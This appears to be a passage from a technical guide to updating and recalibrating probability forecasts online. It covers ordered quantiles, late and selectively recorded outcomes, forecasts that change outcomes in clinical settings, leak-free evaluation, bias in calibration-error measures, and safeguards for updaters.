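*Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023) recalibrates whole distributions with a separate yes-or-no calibrator for each of M probability levels, such as 10% and 20%. When the forecaster gives a probability that the outcome will fall at or below a threshold, the calibrator for that level corrects it. Every calibrator is then updated with whether the outcome fell at or below the forecaster's quantile for its level. With yes-or-no events, each outcome updates only the bin that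 contains its forecast.

Each calibrator can be a randomised method that stays calibrated on any sequence. Deshpande and colleagues prove that the corrected distributions are then calibrated at every threshold, within a small tolerance. They also score nearly as well as the originals, or better, on the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over all thresholds. The calibration error fell from 0.332 to 0.116 on a data set about the energy efficiency of buildings, and from 0.251 to 0.052 on one about the number of Facebook comments. Without the randomisation, the errors were 0.170 and 0.062.

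### Keeping the thresholds in order

Separate calibrators can produce impossible combinations of probabilities, such as a higher corrected chance of demand below 950 MW than of demand below 960 MW. Updaters that track quantiles, the points below which a given share of outcomes should fall, have the same problem. In *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025), Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani ran a separate tracker for each of 23 quantiles of forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. On average, some of the quantiles were out of order in 87% of time steps.

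Ding and colleagues prove that sorting crossed quantiles before publication can ruin calibration. Each tracker adjusts its quantile according to whether that quantile was above the outcome. After sorting, the value published for its level may come from another tracker, so no tracker corrects the errors in the published values.

MultiQT keeps a hidden value for each quantile and publishes an ordered version. Suppose the hidden 50% quantile is 104 deaths and the hidden 60% quantile is 100. MultiQT publishes their average, 102, for both. It then updates each hidden value according to whether the published value was above the outcome. With a step of 1, an outcome of 101 lowers the hidden values by 0.5 and 0.4, to 103.5 and 99.6. An outcome of 110 raises them by 0.5 and 0.6, to 104.5 and 100.6. Either way, the gap between the misordered values shrinks from 4 to 3.9. This pull back toward the right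 order is the key step in proving that every quantile reaches its long-run coverage target, provided that the base forecaster's errors are bounded.

Ding and colleagues applied MultiQT to the forecasts of 15 teams for the 50 US states, one to four weeks ahead. Averaged over the states, every team's calibration improved at every horizon, while the quantile loss stayed about the same or fell slightly. The method also corrected day-ahead forecasts for 490 wind and solar sites in Texas. The quantile loss matters because calibration alone would not rule out forecasts that alternate between too wide and too narrow. Increasing the step size improves the guarantee on calibration but weakens the guarantee on quantile loss.

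The step size also has to match the scale of the errors. Ding and colleagues set it to a tenth of the 90th percentile of the errors over the last 50 time steps. If the step were fixed and the typical error doubled, each outcome would close half as large a share of the gap.

In *Online Conformal Prediction*, Ochoa Rivera and Tewari (2026) offer two other ways to keep intervals for different levels nested. One updates the gaps between neighbouring thresholds instead of the thresholds themselves and never lets a gap fall below a small positive minimum, so the thresholds can't cross. The other updates each threshold separately, averages any that are out of order and continues from the averages. Ding and colleagues prove that an update of this second kind can miss its long-run targets on some sequences, because averaging loses some of the information about past misses. Ochoa Rivera and Tewari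 instead bound the distance between the thresholds and the true quantiles, with a bound that grows as the true quantiles move further.

The Bayesian intervals of Zhang, Lu and Yang automatically stay in order across coverage levels, because every level comes from the same mixture of prior and past errors. However, the method gives up the guarantee that the long-run miss rate reaches its target on every sequence.

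## Late, selected and influenced outcomes

The updating rules so far require that every forecast has an outcome, that the outcome arrives soon after the forecast, and that the forecast does not change it. Many real streams break these conditions, and an updater that ignores this can make a sound forecaster worse.

### Late outcomes

T-MACS is a decision aid that estimates the chance that a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. In *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021) planned to update it with about 14,000 visits to English hospitals. They count any heart attack within 30 days, so the outcomes of roughly the latest 260 patients are always incomplete. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* (Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues, 2018) describes QRISK, a score that estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over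 ten years, so a full set of outcomes takes a decade.

Suppose every outcome arrives D outcomes late. If the level drifts in random steps of variance q, it takes D further steps that the estimate cannot reflect. These steps are independent of everything the updater has received, so they add D × q to the mean squared error:

V = (q + w²s) / (w(2 − w)) + Dq

The term added by the delay does not contain w, so the best update weight stays the same. In the standard example of a 70% forecast whose level moves by 0.5 points per outcome (s = 0.21, q = 0.000025), a delay of 100 outcomes adds 0.0025 to a mean squared error of 0.0023, which raises the typical error from 4.8 to 6.9 points. A delay of one memory length, here 92 outcomes, doubles the mean squared error.

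Under a steady drift of d per outcome, a delay of D outcomes increases the estimate's lag from d/w to d/w + dD. The mean squared error is then about d²(1/w + D)² + ws/2, and the w that minimizes it increases with the delay. The table uses the same random steps and a steady drift of 0.01 points per outcome.

| Delay (outcomes) | Random steps: best w | Typical error (points) | Steady drift: best w | Typical error (points) |
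|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 4.8 | 0.0058 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 6.9 | 0.0068 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 16.5 | 0.0143 | 11.4 |

Adjusting w for the delay reduces the error only a little. With a delay of 1,000, keeping the old weight of 0.0058 would give a typical error of 12.0 points under steady drift, compared with 11.4 for the adjusted weight.

The updater does much more damage if it compares each late outcome with the corrected forecast it issued at the time, because it keeps correcting an error that it has already corrected. The estimate overshoots, and its swings grow when w × D exceeds about 1.6, as it does with w = 0.02 and a delay of 100. The updater should store the raw forecast and, when the outcome arrives, compute the step from that forecast and the current intercept and slope.

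### Estimating the base rate while waiting

The forecasts are available at once and contain some information about a change in the base rate. If events become more common, the base forecaster will issue more high forecasts. Under label shift, where only the base rate changes, an updater can work out the size of the change without any outcomes.

Suppose a test is positive for 80% of cases with the event and 20% of cases without it. At a base rate of 20%, a calibrated forecaster says 50% after a positive test and 5.9% after a negative one. The base rate then rises to 40%, and the share of positive tests rises from 32% to 44%. The average forecast rises only from 20% to 25%, because the forecaster still assumes the old base rate. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm recovers the new one:

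1. Start with the old base rate as the estimate.
2. Multiply the odds of every forecast by the odds of the estimate, divided by the odds of the old base rate.
3. Take the average of the corrected forecasts as the new estimate, and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

In the example, the successive estimates of the base rate are 25%, 30%, 33% and 35%, and they settle at 40%. The forecasts of 50% and 5.9% become 73% and 14%, which is the same as raising the intercept by 0.98. Here 100 forecasts without outcomes give as much information about the base rate as 35 outcomes would. The equivalent number of outcomes is higher for a forecaster who separates cases better, and zero for one who always gives the same forecast.

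The label-shift assumption can fail badly. In British heart surgery, EuroSCORE's average forecast death rate rose while the actual death rate fell. An updater that assumed label shift would have raised forecasts that were already too high. It is safer to use the label-shift estimate as a temporary prior for the intercept and let real outcomes override it as they arrive.

Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, turn this into a streaming method for classifiers with many classes. They use a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over the class shares that works like counts of imaginary earlier cases. After each new case, the algorithm adds that case's corrected class probabilities to these counts and computes new shares. It then resets the counts in proportion to the new shares, with the largest count near a constant c. A larger c makes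 the estimate slower to adapt but more accurate, as a longer memory would.

The tests used image classifiers trained on unbalanced data. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the streaming estimate was slightly closer to the true class shares than the best earlier method, which processes all the images together (a divergence of 0.224 against 0.229 in the most unbalanced test). On a data set with 100 classes and a milder imbalance in training, it was worse (0.082 against 0.069). The estimate took 1,500 to 2,000 images to settle with 100 classes and 10,000 to 11,000 on ImageNet. Each test stream had one new class mix that stayed fixed, so the tests show how fast the estimate settles but give little evidence of how well it follows a base rate that keeps moving.

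The published formula also needs a change for yes-or-no events. It subtracts 1 from each imaginary count, which with two classes pushes the estimate toward the more common one. With c = 100, a correct estimate of 20% would fall close to zero within about 30 cases even if nothing had changed. Removing the subtraction makes the rule a running average of the corrected forecasts.

### Questions that resolve early

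Suppose a forecaster considers 100 possible events on 1 January and correctly gives each a 30% chance of happening by 31 December. If the events that happen are spread evenly over the year, about 15 have happened by the end of June, and those questions have resolved yes. No question has resolved no yet, because the other events can still happen. The table shows how a running average with w = 0.02 adjusts a raw 30% forecast if it uses each outcome as soon as the question resolves.

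| Date | Outcomes received | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | none | 30% |
| 30 June | 15 yes | 48% |
| 30 December | 30 yes | 62% |
| 31 December | 30 yes, 70 no | 15% |

The forecaster was right throughout. Counting the open questions as no gives the opposite error, since 15 events in 100 questions at the end of June would suggest a frequency of 15%. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, address this error in online advertising, where a click counts as a failure until the user buys something.

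Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew their exact probabilities. When he evaluated the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, they looked too low. He also checked 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Only 35 of the questions had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them raised the observed frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

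A similar pattern appears in questions that ask for a date. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, 7 of 41 such questions had resolved, 6 of them earlier than predicted. The questions that resolve first are mostly the ones with early answers, so this doesn't by itself show that forecasters expect AI progress to be too slow. The author therefore checked how many of all 41 questions the forecasters had expected to resolve by then.

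Lehmann's simplest remedy is to use a question only after its scheduled deadline, even if it resolved months earlier. All 100 questions then enter together, and the updater should give them equal weight. For a forecaster who opens 100 one-year questions a year at a steady pace, this delays updates by about 100 outcomes, the case that raised the typical error to 6.9 points.

A better remedy, which Lehmann also recommends, is to collect forecasts that spread the probability over time. Suppose the forecaster gives each of 100 events a 15% chance of happening by 30 June. If 15 have happened by then, the 15 yes and 85 no are a complete set of outcomes for that date. The 85 open questions form a new set for the second half of the year, each with a 17.6% chance. Without such forecasts, the updater can assume a constant risk. In 2008 the US Geological Survey gave 30-year probabilities for large earthquakes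 in California, and in 2019 one struck near Ridgecrest, in an area with a probability below 10%. At constant risk, 10% over 30 years is 3.8% over the first 11, so the forecast can already be tested, although a single earthquake is weak evidence.

The updater can also weight each resolved question by the inverse of its chance of having resolved by then. If half of the events that will happen this year happen by the end of June, each yes counts double, and 15 yeses in 100 questions become 30. This estimate is noisier, with a standard error of 7.1 points, compared with 4.6 when all the questions have resolved. At the end of January, each yes would count twelve times and the standard error would be 19 points.

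This weighting requires knowing when events tend to happen. An advertising model by Olivier Chapelle estimates that timing from the data. According to *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019), it combines one model of whether a click leads to a purchase with another of the delay, which it assumes to be exponential. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) notes that such methods often assume a stable pattern of delays. If only 30% of the year's events came before July, 9 questions would have resolved yes, and doubling that count would give an estimate of 18% instead of 30%.

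Advertisers who train on a continuous stream often don't wait for outcomes. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a pipeline that immediately records every click as a failure, then adds a second record, a success, if the user buys. With 100 clicks and 30 purchases, the stream holds 130 records with a success rate of 23%. Dividing successes by failures instead of by all records gives the correct 30%. However, buyers are overrepresented because they appear twice. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) corrects this by also adding a second record for each confirmed failure, then reweighting.

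Forecasts with deadlines can also have a real bias in the opposite direction. Metaculus awards points when a question resolves, and some questions can resolve early only if the event happens. On these, a forecaster who prefers early rewards gains by overstating the event's chance. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) prove that this incentive exists under any proper score. They also compared 798 such questions with 775 that had a fixed resolution date, using only questions whose deadlines had passed. Events forecast at 25% happened 17.1% of the time in the first group and 23.2% in the second.

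The gap remained after they balanced the topics and compared each forecaster only with their own record. Impatience could explain it, but so could slowness to lower a forecast as a deadline approaches. Either way, an updater should give the two kinds of question separate intercepts, about −0.5 and −0.1 at a forecast of 25%. An updater that used early resolutions naively would raise forecasts that need lowering.

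### Outcomes that nobody records

Some outcomes are never recorded, and the effect on calibration depends on why. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) considers evaluations that begin when something extreme has happened. Even a calibrated forecaster then appears to have underestimated extreme events. Suppose an organisation logs every incident but only half of the days without one. For 1,000 calibrated forecasts of 5%, the log would contain 50 events and 475 non-events, an event rate of 9.5%. This selection multiplies the odds of an event by the ratio of the two recording rates, here 2, so an updater would raise its intercept by 0.69. If the organisation knows both rates, it can subtract that amount from the intercept.

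The forecast often affects which outcomes are observed. A hospital may run a diagnostic test only on patients whose forecast is above 20%, and so learn nothing about the outcomes of the others. If the forecast alone decides who gets the test, the outcomes above 20% are still a fair sample for those forecasts, but any correction below 20% is an extrapolation. Doctors usually also use their own judgement, which can bias the sample. Suppose 100 patients have a forecast of 10%, which is correct on average, and doctors test the 20 who look most ill. If 6 of those 20 have the disease and 4 of the other 80 do, the recorded rate is 30%, and the updater wrongly raises the forecast from 10% to 30%.

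The threshold can also make an underestimate permanent. If a few chance misses lower a group's forecasts from 22% to 19%, the hospital stops testing that group, and no new outcomes can raise the forecasts. Forecasts that are too high get corrected because testing continues. The hospital can correct underestimates too if it tests a random sample of patients below the threshold. If it tests one in twenty, the updater should count each of those outcomes twenty times when pooling them with the others.

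### Forecasts that change the outcome

Acting on a warning can prevent the event it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure stays up. The record then shows high forecasts followed by few events, so an updater would lower the forecasts.

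*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers patients whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose doctors treat half of these patients when the score is 30%, and proportionally more or fewer at other scores. The first score is 50%, so doctors treat 83% of the patients and 17% have the event. A model refitted to those outcomes gives a score of 17%, so doctors treat only 28% and the event rate rises to 39%. Further refits give scores of 39%, 24%, 34% and 27%, and the scores eventually settle at 30%. That score is perfectly calibrated, but doctors then treat only half of these patients, compared with 83% at the first score.

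Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that if treatment responds too strongly to the score, the scores from successive models alternate between two values instead of settling. In the extreme case, doctors treat everyone with a score above 20% and nobody else. A score of 50% then leads them to treat everyone, which lowers the next model's score to 10%. At 10% they treat nobody, and the following score returns to 50%.

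A streaming updater avoids the swings, but its result is hardly better. With w = 0.02 and the 20% threshold, the score falls from 50% to 20% after about 69 treated patients. It then stays near 20%, doctors treat about three quarters of patients, and 20% of all patients have the event. The score would therefore pass a calibration check, even though treating everyone would have halved the number of events.

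The loop can also confirm a bad forecast. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get ECMO and die, and the updated model gives 0%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* studies models that cause harm while their measured accuracy stays good, and finds that a loss of discrimination after deployment can be a sign of benefit. Outside medicine, *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* notes that rebels may move elsewhere when a forecast of violence draws troops to an area.

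The forecast's influence on outcomes is not a problem if nobody acts on the forecast, or if users want the risk under current care, for example to plan hospital beds. If the forecast is supposed to show who needs treatment, the updater needs outcomes that the forecast did not influence.

One way to get outcomes that the model has not influenced is to hold out a small random share of patients. The hospital does not compute scores for these patients, treats them as it would without the model, and updates the model only on them. Patients who were scored but not treated are no substitute, because they are the ones doctors considered safe. For example, if 100 patients have a score of 50% and doctors treat the 80 who look worst, the other 20 might have a risk of only 10%.

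Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate how many patients to hold out for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they arrive at 10,271, or 2.6%, based partly on synthetic data. If a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of training cases, the best number to hold out grows with the square root of the population. Correcting only the intercept takes fewer cases, and at a risk of 2.4%, about 1,900 pregnancies would bring its standard error down to 0.15.

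A small held-out set makes it harder for an updater to follow drift. If only 5% of cases provide usable outcomes, the calibration drifts 20 times as much between one usable outcome and the next. In the standard example, the typical error rises from 4.8 points to about 10, even with the best weight for the new conditions. Holding patients out is also an ethical problem, because they go without the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternative is a worse score for everyone, but they accept that a held-out set can't be used where no patient may go without a score.

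The other main remedy is to model the treatment. A treatment that lowers the risk from 50% to 10% lowers the logit by 2.2. The updater can subtract 2.2 from the logit of each treated patient's forecast before comparing it with the outcome, so that a prevented event no longer counts as a forecast error. This requires a record of who received the treatment and a reliable estimate of its effect, preferably from a randomised trial. If the true effect is only 1.5 and everyone gets the treatment, 18% of patients have the event instead of the expected 10%. The updater would treat the excess as forecast error and raise the predicted untreated risk from 50% to 67%.

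Liley and colleagues also suggest setting a fixed treatment for each score, which makes the treatment's effect easier to estimate but takes the decision away from doctors. Reynard and colleagues acknowledge that using T-MACS changes the relation between its predictors and heart attacks. Patient representatives asked for human oversight at first, so the plan is to update the model every three months in the first year and after every patient after that. Quarterly updates give people time to notice a feedback loop but do not remove it.

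## Testing an updater and recognising its failures

A test should give the updater the same outcomes, with the same delays, that it would get in use. It also needs a score that stays reliable on short records. Baselines are needed too, because almost any correction improves a badly miscalibrated forecaster.

### Replaying the record

The test builds on the replay that sets the update weight and keeps its rule about dates: no outcome counts before the day it became known. The memory length, the prior and any limits on the map come from an earlier period, and the test covers a later one. Each day of the later period has three steps:

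1. Score the stored forecasts whose outcomes have just arrived, for the updater and for every baseline.
2. Update the map with those outcomes, but leave the settings as they are.
3. Correct and store the day's new forecasts.

At the end, subtract the updater's loss from the baseline's loss for each forecast, and average the differences.

Data-stream researchers call this prequential or test-then-train evaluation. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) notes that it gives more pessimistic results than a holdout test, because the average includes the early period when the model has learned little. Scoring only the later period removes most of that effect.

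Choosing the updater's memory length on the test period makes the updater look better than it is. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) selects its settings only on validation windows inside a walk-forward test, which moves through the data in time order. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes a variant that leaves a gap between the fitting data and the test data to make the two more independent. A gap of a few weeks helps when outcomes come in clusters, as when several forecasts concern the same storm.

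Shuffling the record before splitting it puts outcomes from after the test dates into the map's fitting data. In Liu's advertising data, the logistic regression model's calibration error on a random split was only 55% to 62% of its error on the nearest future day. A subtler leak arises when a forecaster answers the same question on several dates. Murphy tested recalibration by leaving out one forecast at a time, so other forecasts on the same question stayed in the fitting data, and he warns that the results may be optimistic. Replaying the record by date avoids this leak, because a question's outcome is used to fit the map only after the question resolves, when nobody is forecasting it any more.

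### Three baselines

Comparing the updater with the unchanged forecaster shows whether the correction is worth making. The unchanged forecaster does better more often than one might expect, as it did in many of Liu's tests with short windows. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied language models that grade other models' answers and state how likely each answer is to be correct. An intercept and slope fitted on one type of task and applied to another did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a slope fitted to just 16 outcomes from the new task.

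The second baseline is a one-off fit, with an intercept and slope estimated on all data before the test period and then held fixed. If the updater beats the unchanged forecaster but not the one-off fit, the forecaster has a steady bias and continuous updating adds nothing. The results for EuroSCORE II in the Netherlands were much like this.

The third is a logistic map refitted to a sliding window whose length is also chosen in the earlier period. It uses the same kind of information as the updater, so a large difference between the two usually points to a mistake in the recursion, a bad starting value or a step size that doesn't suit the forecasts.

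Scoring the raw and corrected forecasts on the same outcomes removes most of the noise from the comparison. Suppose the raw forecast is 70%, the updater corrects it to 65%, and the true probability is 65%. The correction lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0025. The difference between the two scores on a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.048, so it takes about 1,500 outcomes for the gain to reach two standard errors. If the two forecasts were scored on different sets of outcomes, it would take about 36,000 in each set.

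These figures assume independent outcomes. When outcomes are clustered, the usual remedy is a block bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole stretches of time. Even this can understate the uncertainty. Using a bootstrap, Liu found 43 of 48 changes in calibration error to be significant, but 20 of those 43 were no larger than the variation from retraining the same model with a different random seed. Repeating the test over several periods, and with several versions of the base forecaster, is a better safeguard than a narrow interval from one run.

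Plotting the running total of the loss differences against time also shows when the updater helped. If the total climbs steadily, the updater helps most of the time. If it rises in a single jump, the whole gain came from one episode, and the average is a poor guide to performance in ordinary conditions.

### The leak in multi-step forecasts

Many published tests of online forecasting break the rule about dates without appearing to. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, explain how this happens with a model that forecasts four steps at once. At time 11, the model learns from the true values of steps 8 to 11 and then issues a forecast for steps 9 to 12. The test scores that forecast at time 12, although the model had already trained on the true values for three of the four steps. With a horizon of 48 steps, it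 would have already trained on 47 of the 48 values.

In the corrected procedure, a forecast issued at time 10 covers steps 11 to 14, so nobody can score it in full before time 14. Lau and colleagues applied this rule to the older methods by delaying each update until the actual values for the whole forecast had been observed. The table gives the mean squared error of a simple linear model on hourly data from an electricity transformer. The last column shows their own method, which learns from recent fully observed forecasts and adds a small correction model that also uses partly observed ones.

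| Horizon | Never updated | Updated after each complete forecast | Method of Lau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.470 | 0.386 | 0.365 |
| 24 hours | 2.269 | 3.038 | 1.701 |
| 48 hours | 3.389 | 6.251 | 3.082 |

Plain updating helped at the one-hour horizon but hurt at 24 and 48 hours. The result depends on the data. The same updates beat the frozen model at every horizon on the electricity use of 321 clients, but they made the one-hour forecasts of road traffic diverge.

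Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of the leak by updating three models on five data sets in two ways. One used the newest forecast whose true values were all known, and the other used the previous step's forecast, whose true values would not all be known yet in practice. Mean squared error was 107% higher on average without the leak, and the gap tended to grow with the forecast horizon.

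The leak also changed which model looked best. On transformer data recorded every 15 minutes, with forecasts 24 steps ahead, OneNet had an error of 0.173 with the leak, compared with 0.245 for PatchTST. Without the leak, OneNet's error was 1.335 and PatchTST's was 0.455. Later work, such as *Unmix Drift* (2026), starts from the leak-free setting.

The same mistake is easy to make with probabilities. If a forecaster states each day the chance of an event within the next 30 days, an updater that learns today from yesterday's forecast is using outcomes from 29 days that haven't happened yet.

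### Calibration error on short records

Calibration error is the natural score for an updater, but on a short record it mostly measures chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster has said 50% twenty times. The observed frequency has a standard error of 11.2 percentage points. Calibration error uses the absolute gap between 50% and that frequency, so chance deviations in opposite directions don't cancel. The average gap is the standard error times √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, or about 9 points.

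Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. The bias is largest for a perfectly calibrated forecaster and shrinks once the true error is well above the noise. The table applies their formula to a single bin of 50% forecasts.

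| Outcomes in the bin | Average measured gap, calibrated forecaster (points) | Average measured gap, forecaster 5 points off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 5.0 |

With 20 outcomes, the measure barely distinguishes a calibrated forecaster from one that is 5 points off. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn that small patient groups will therefore look worse calibrated than large ones, even if the model works equally well for both. Similarly, in a monthly report on an updater, a month with few outcomes will look badly calibrated.

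The bias can also favour the wrong updater. A map that squeezes all the forecasts toward 50% puts them into fewer bins, with more outcomes in each. If the number per bin rises from 20 to 50, the gap expected by chance falls from 8.9 to 5.6 points, so calibration seems to improve even if the map did nothing useful. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) finds that the bias grows as calibration gets better, which makes measured improvements unreliable.

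*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) shows that the measure of calibration error can affect which recalibration method is chosen. For each of ten image classifiers, the paper used the standard measure, with bins of equal width, to choose among three methods. This led to the best method, as judged by a smooth curve fitted to the data, for only three classifiers. Using a measure with equal numbers of forecasts per bin, and as many bins as possible while the observed frequencies still rise from bin to bin, led to the best method for seven.

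One method, from Sadatsafavi and colleagues, corrects the bias by finding the true error that would produce the measured one on average. In the 50% bin with 20 outcomes, a measured gap of 10 points becomes about 5.5, and any gap below 8.9 becomes zero. In their simulations, the version that applies one scaling factor to the whole calibration curve removed the most bias, though it could slightly increase the average error where the bias was already small. *V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates calibration error on data held out from the fit, where noise can only lower the estimate.

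The Brier score and log loss avoid the problem because they compare each forecast directly with its outcome and never estimate a frequency. The average difference between two forecasters' scores is therefore right on average with 20 outcomes or 20,000, though it is noisier with 20. In Liu's tests, recalibration moved the calibration error and the log loss in opposite directions in 9 of 48 cases. When these two measures disagree on a short record, the log loss is more reliable. Afrin and Shihab use the Brier score and log loss as their main measures and binned calibration error as a secondary one.

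### Correlated errors

A paired comparison can show that an updater does badly without showing why. The updater's sequence of errors gives some evidence of whether its memory is too short or too long.

Take the running average again, and let the error be the outcome minus the forecast. It has two parts:

error = gap + chance deviation

The gap is how far the true level lies above the estimate, and its mean square is V, the mean squared error of the next forecast. The chance deviation has variance s. After the update, the gap becomes

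next gap = (1 − w) × gap − w × chance deviation + step

The next error is this new gap plus a fresh chance deviation. To find the covariance of two successive errors, multiply them and take the average. The two gap terms contribute (1 − w)V and the two terms with the old chance deviation contribute −ws. All the other products average zero, so

covariance = (1 − w)V − ws

The first term is the lag left after the update, which pushes the next error in the same direction as the last. The second is the overreaction to noise, which pushes it in the opposite direction. Successive errors are therefore positively correlated when the memory is too long and negatively correlated when it is too short. The two terms cancel when w = V/(V + s), which is the Kalman gain and hence the best weight.

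*Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) credits Thomas Kailath with showing in 1970 that the errors of an optimal filter are uncorrelated. Raman Mehra used this result to find the right gain from the errors of a badly tuned filter. Different combinations of drift and noise can lead to the same gain, so uncorrelated errors confirm the gain but not the estimates of q and s used to calculate it.

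With yes-or-no outcomes, the correlation is tiny. The table uses the standard example of a 70% forecast (s = 0.21, q = 0.000025), where the best weight is 0.011. The third column gives the number of outcomes needed for the correlation to reach two standard errors.

| Update weight w | Correlation of successive errors | Outcomes needed to see it | Typical size of 100-outcome block averages, relative to chance |
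|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | +0.028 | 5,200 | 1.9 |
| 0.005 | +0.009 | 47,000 | 1.3 |
| 0.011 | 0.000 | – | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | −0.007 | 80,000 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | −0.024 | 7,000 | 0.5 |

Few forecasters have 5,000 outcomes, but averaging the errors over blocks reveals the pattern much sooner. The correlation fades slowly, by a factor of 1 − w with each further outcome, so with w = 0.05 every error has a slight negative correlation with each of the next few dozen. A block average adds up these correlations.

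The check divides the record into blocks of 100 forecasts. In each block, it adds up the errors and divides the sum by √(sum of q(1 − q)), where q is here the corrected probability. If the weight is right, the root mean square of the results over the blocks is about 1. With ten blocks, it then falls between about 0.6 and 1.4 in 95% of records. By a rough calculation, the check on those 1,000 outcomes detects a weight of 0.05 about four times in five and a weight of 0.002 about two times in three. It won't distinguish 0.011 from 0.02, but the forecasts are almost equally good with either.

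Block averages that are too steady are a warning sign, because the errors in a block always add up to the change in the estimate divided by w. If w is large, that sum stays small however badly the updater follows noise. For prediction intervals, the equivalent warning sign is a miss count that stays too close to its target.

Both checks can mislead when outcomes are clustered or late. Clustered outcomes make errors positively correlated even with the best weight, and shortening the memory would then make the updater perform worse. If outcomes arrive 100 forecasts late, nearby errors share drift that no updater could have seen, so each error should be compared with the newest error known when its forecast was issued. *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering* notes that older methods for estimating the noise from such correlations can diverge or give very inaccurate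 results on finite data. The correlations are therefore better for checking a weight than for setting it automatically.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Block averages of the errors vary less than chance predicts | Memory too short | Halve w and test again |
| Block averages vary more than chance predicts | Memory too long, or clustered outcomes | Double w if outcomes are independent; otherwise count each cluster as fewer outcomes |
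| Updater loses to the unchanged forecaster in most periods | Little to correct, so the map adds only noise | Strengthen the prior, lower w or stop updating |
| Updater beats the unchanged forecaster but not the one-off fit | Steady bias without drift | Use the fixed correction |
| Good results in the replay, poor results in use | Replay used outcomes too early, or the memory was tuned on the test period | Check the dates and repeat the test on a later period |
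| One outcome moves the forecasts by many points | Windup after a run of similar forecasts, or a weak starting value | Feed the prior back at each step and limit the step |
| Corrections swing up and down with growing size | Updater compares late outcomes with already corrected forecasts | Compute each step from the raw forecast and the current map |
| Forecasts climb for months, then fall when deadlines pass | Events resolve earlier than non-events | Use each question only after its deadline |
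| Calibration error falls but log loss rises | Too few outcomes per bin, or forecasts squeezed together | Judge by log loss |
| Slope close to zero or negative | Base forecaster no longer ranks cases well | Refit the base forecaster |

### Safeguards in use

Limiting the map reduces the damage a bad update can do. The Nasdaq-100 study, *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, does not adjust forecasts until 104 outcomes are known for its statistical model and 26 for its language model, and it keeps the output of one of its maps between 1% and 99%. That range caps the log loss of any single forecast from that map at 4.6. However, when an event's true probability is 0.1%, forecasting 1% adds about 0.007 to the average log loss.

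Limiting the raw forecasts in the same way before they enter the map also makes the updates less extreme. If the updater with a gradient step of 0.05 treats a 99.9% forecast that turns out wrong as a 99% forecast, the slope falls from 1 to 0.77 instead of 0.655.

Afrin and Shihab do not allow a negative slope, so a few unlucky outcomes cannot reverse the order of the forecasts. In Gupta and Ramdas's simulation, however, the base model came to predict the opposite of what happened, and the online map recovered by reversing the order, which this limit would have prevented. When a slope reaches its limit, someone should therefore check the base forecaster.

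A log lets the operator trace failures. For each forecast, it should record the raw and corrected probabilities, the intercept and slope used, the version of the base forecaster, and the dates of issue and outcome. The operator can then test any change to the updater on past forecasts before adopting it, and restore last week's map if this week's is bad.

Liu could explain the worst failure in the advertising study because the program had logged the average error in each fitting window. The logistic regression's forecasts for the evening of 28 October were 0.71 percentage points too low, so the map raised the forecasts for the next day. But the forecasts for 29 October were 0.31 points too high even before the map raised them, and the calibration error rose from 0.54 to 1.12 points.

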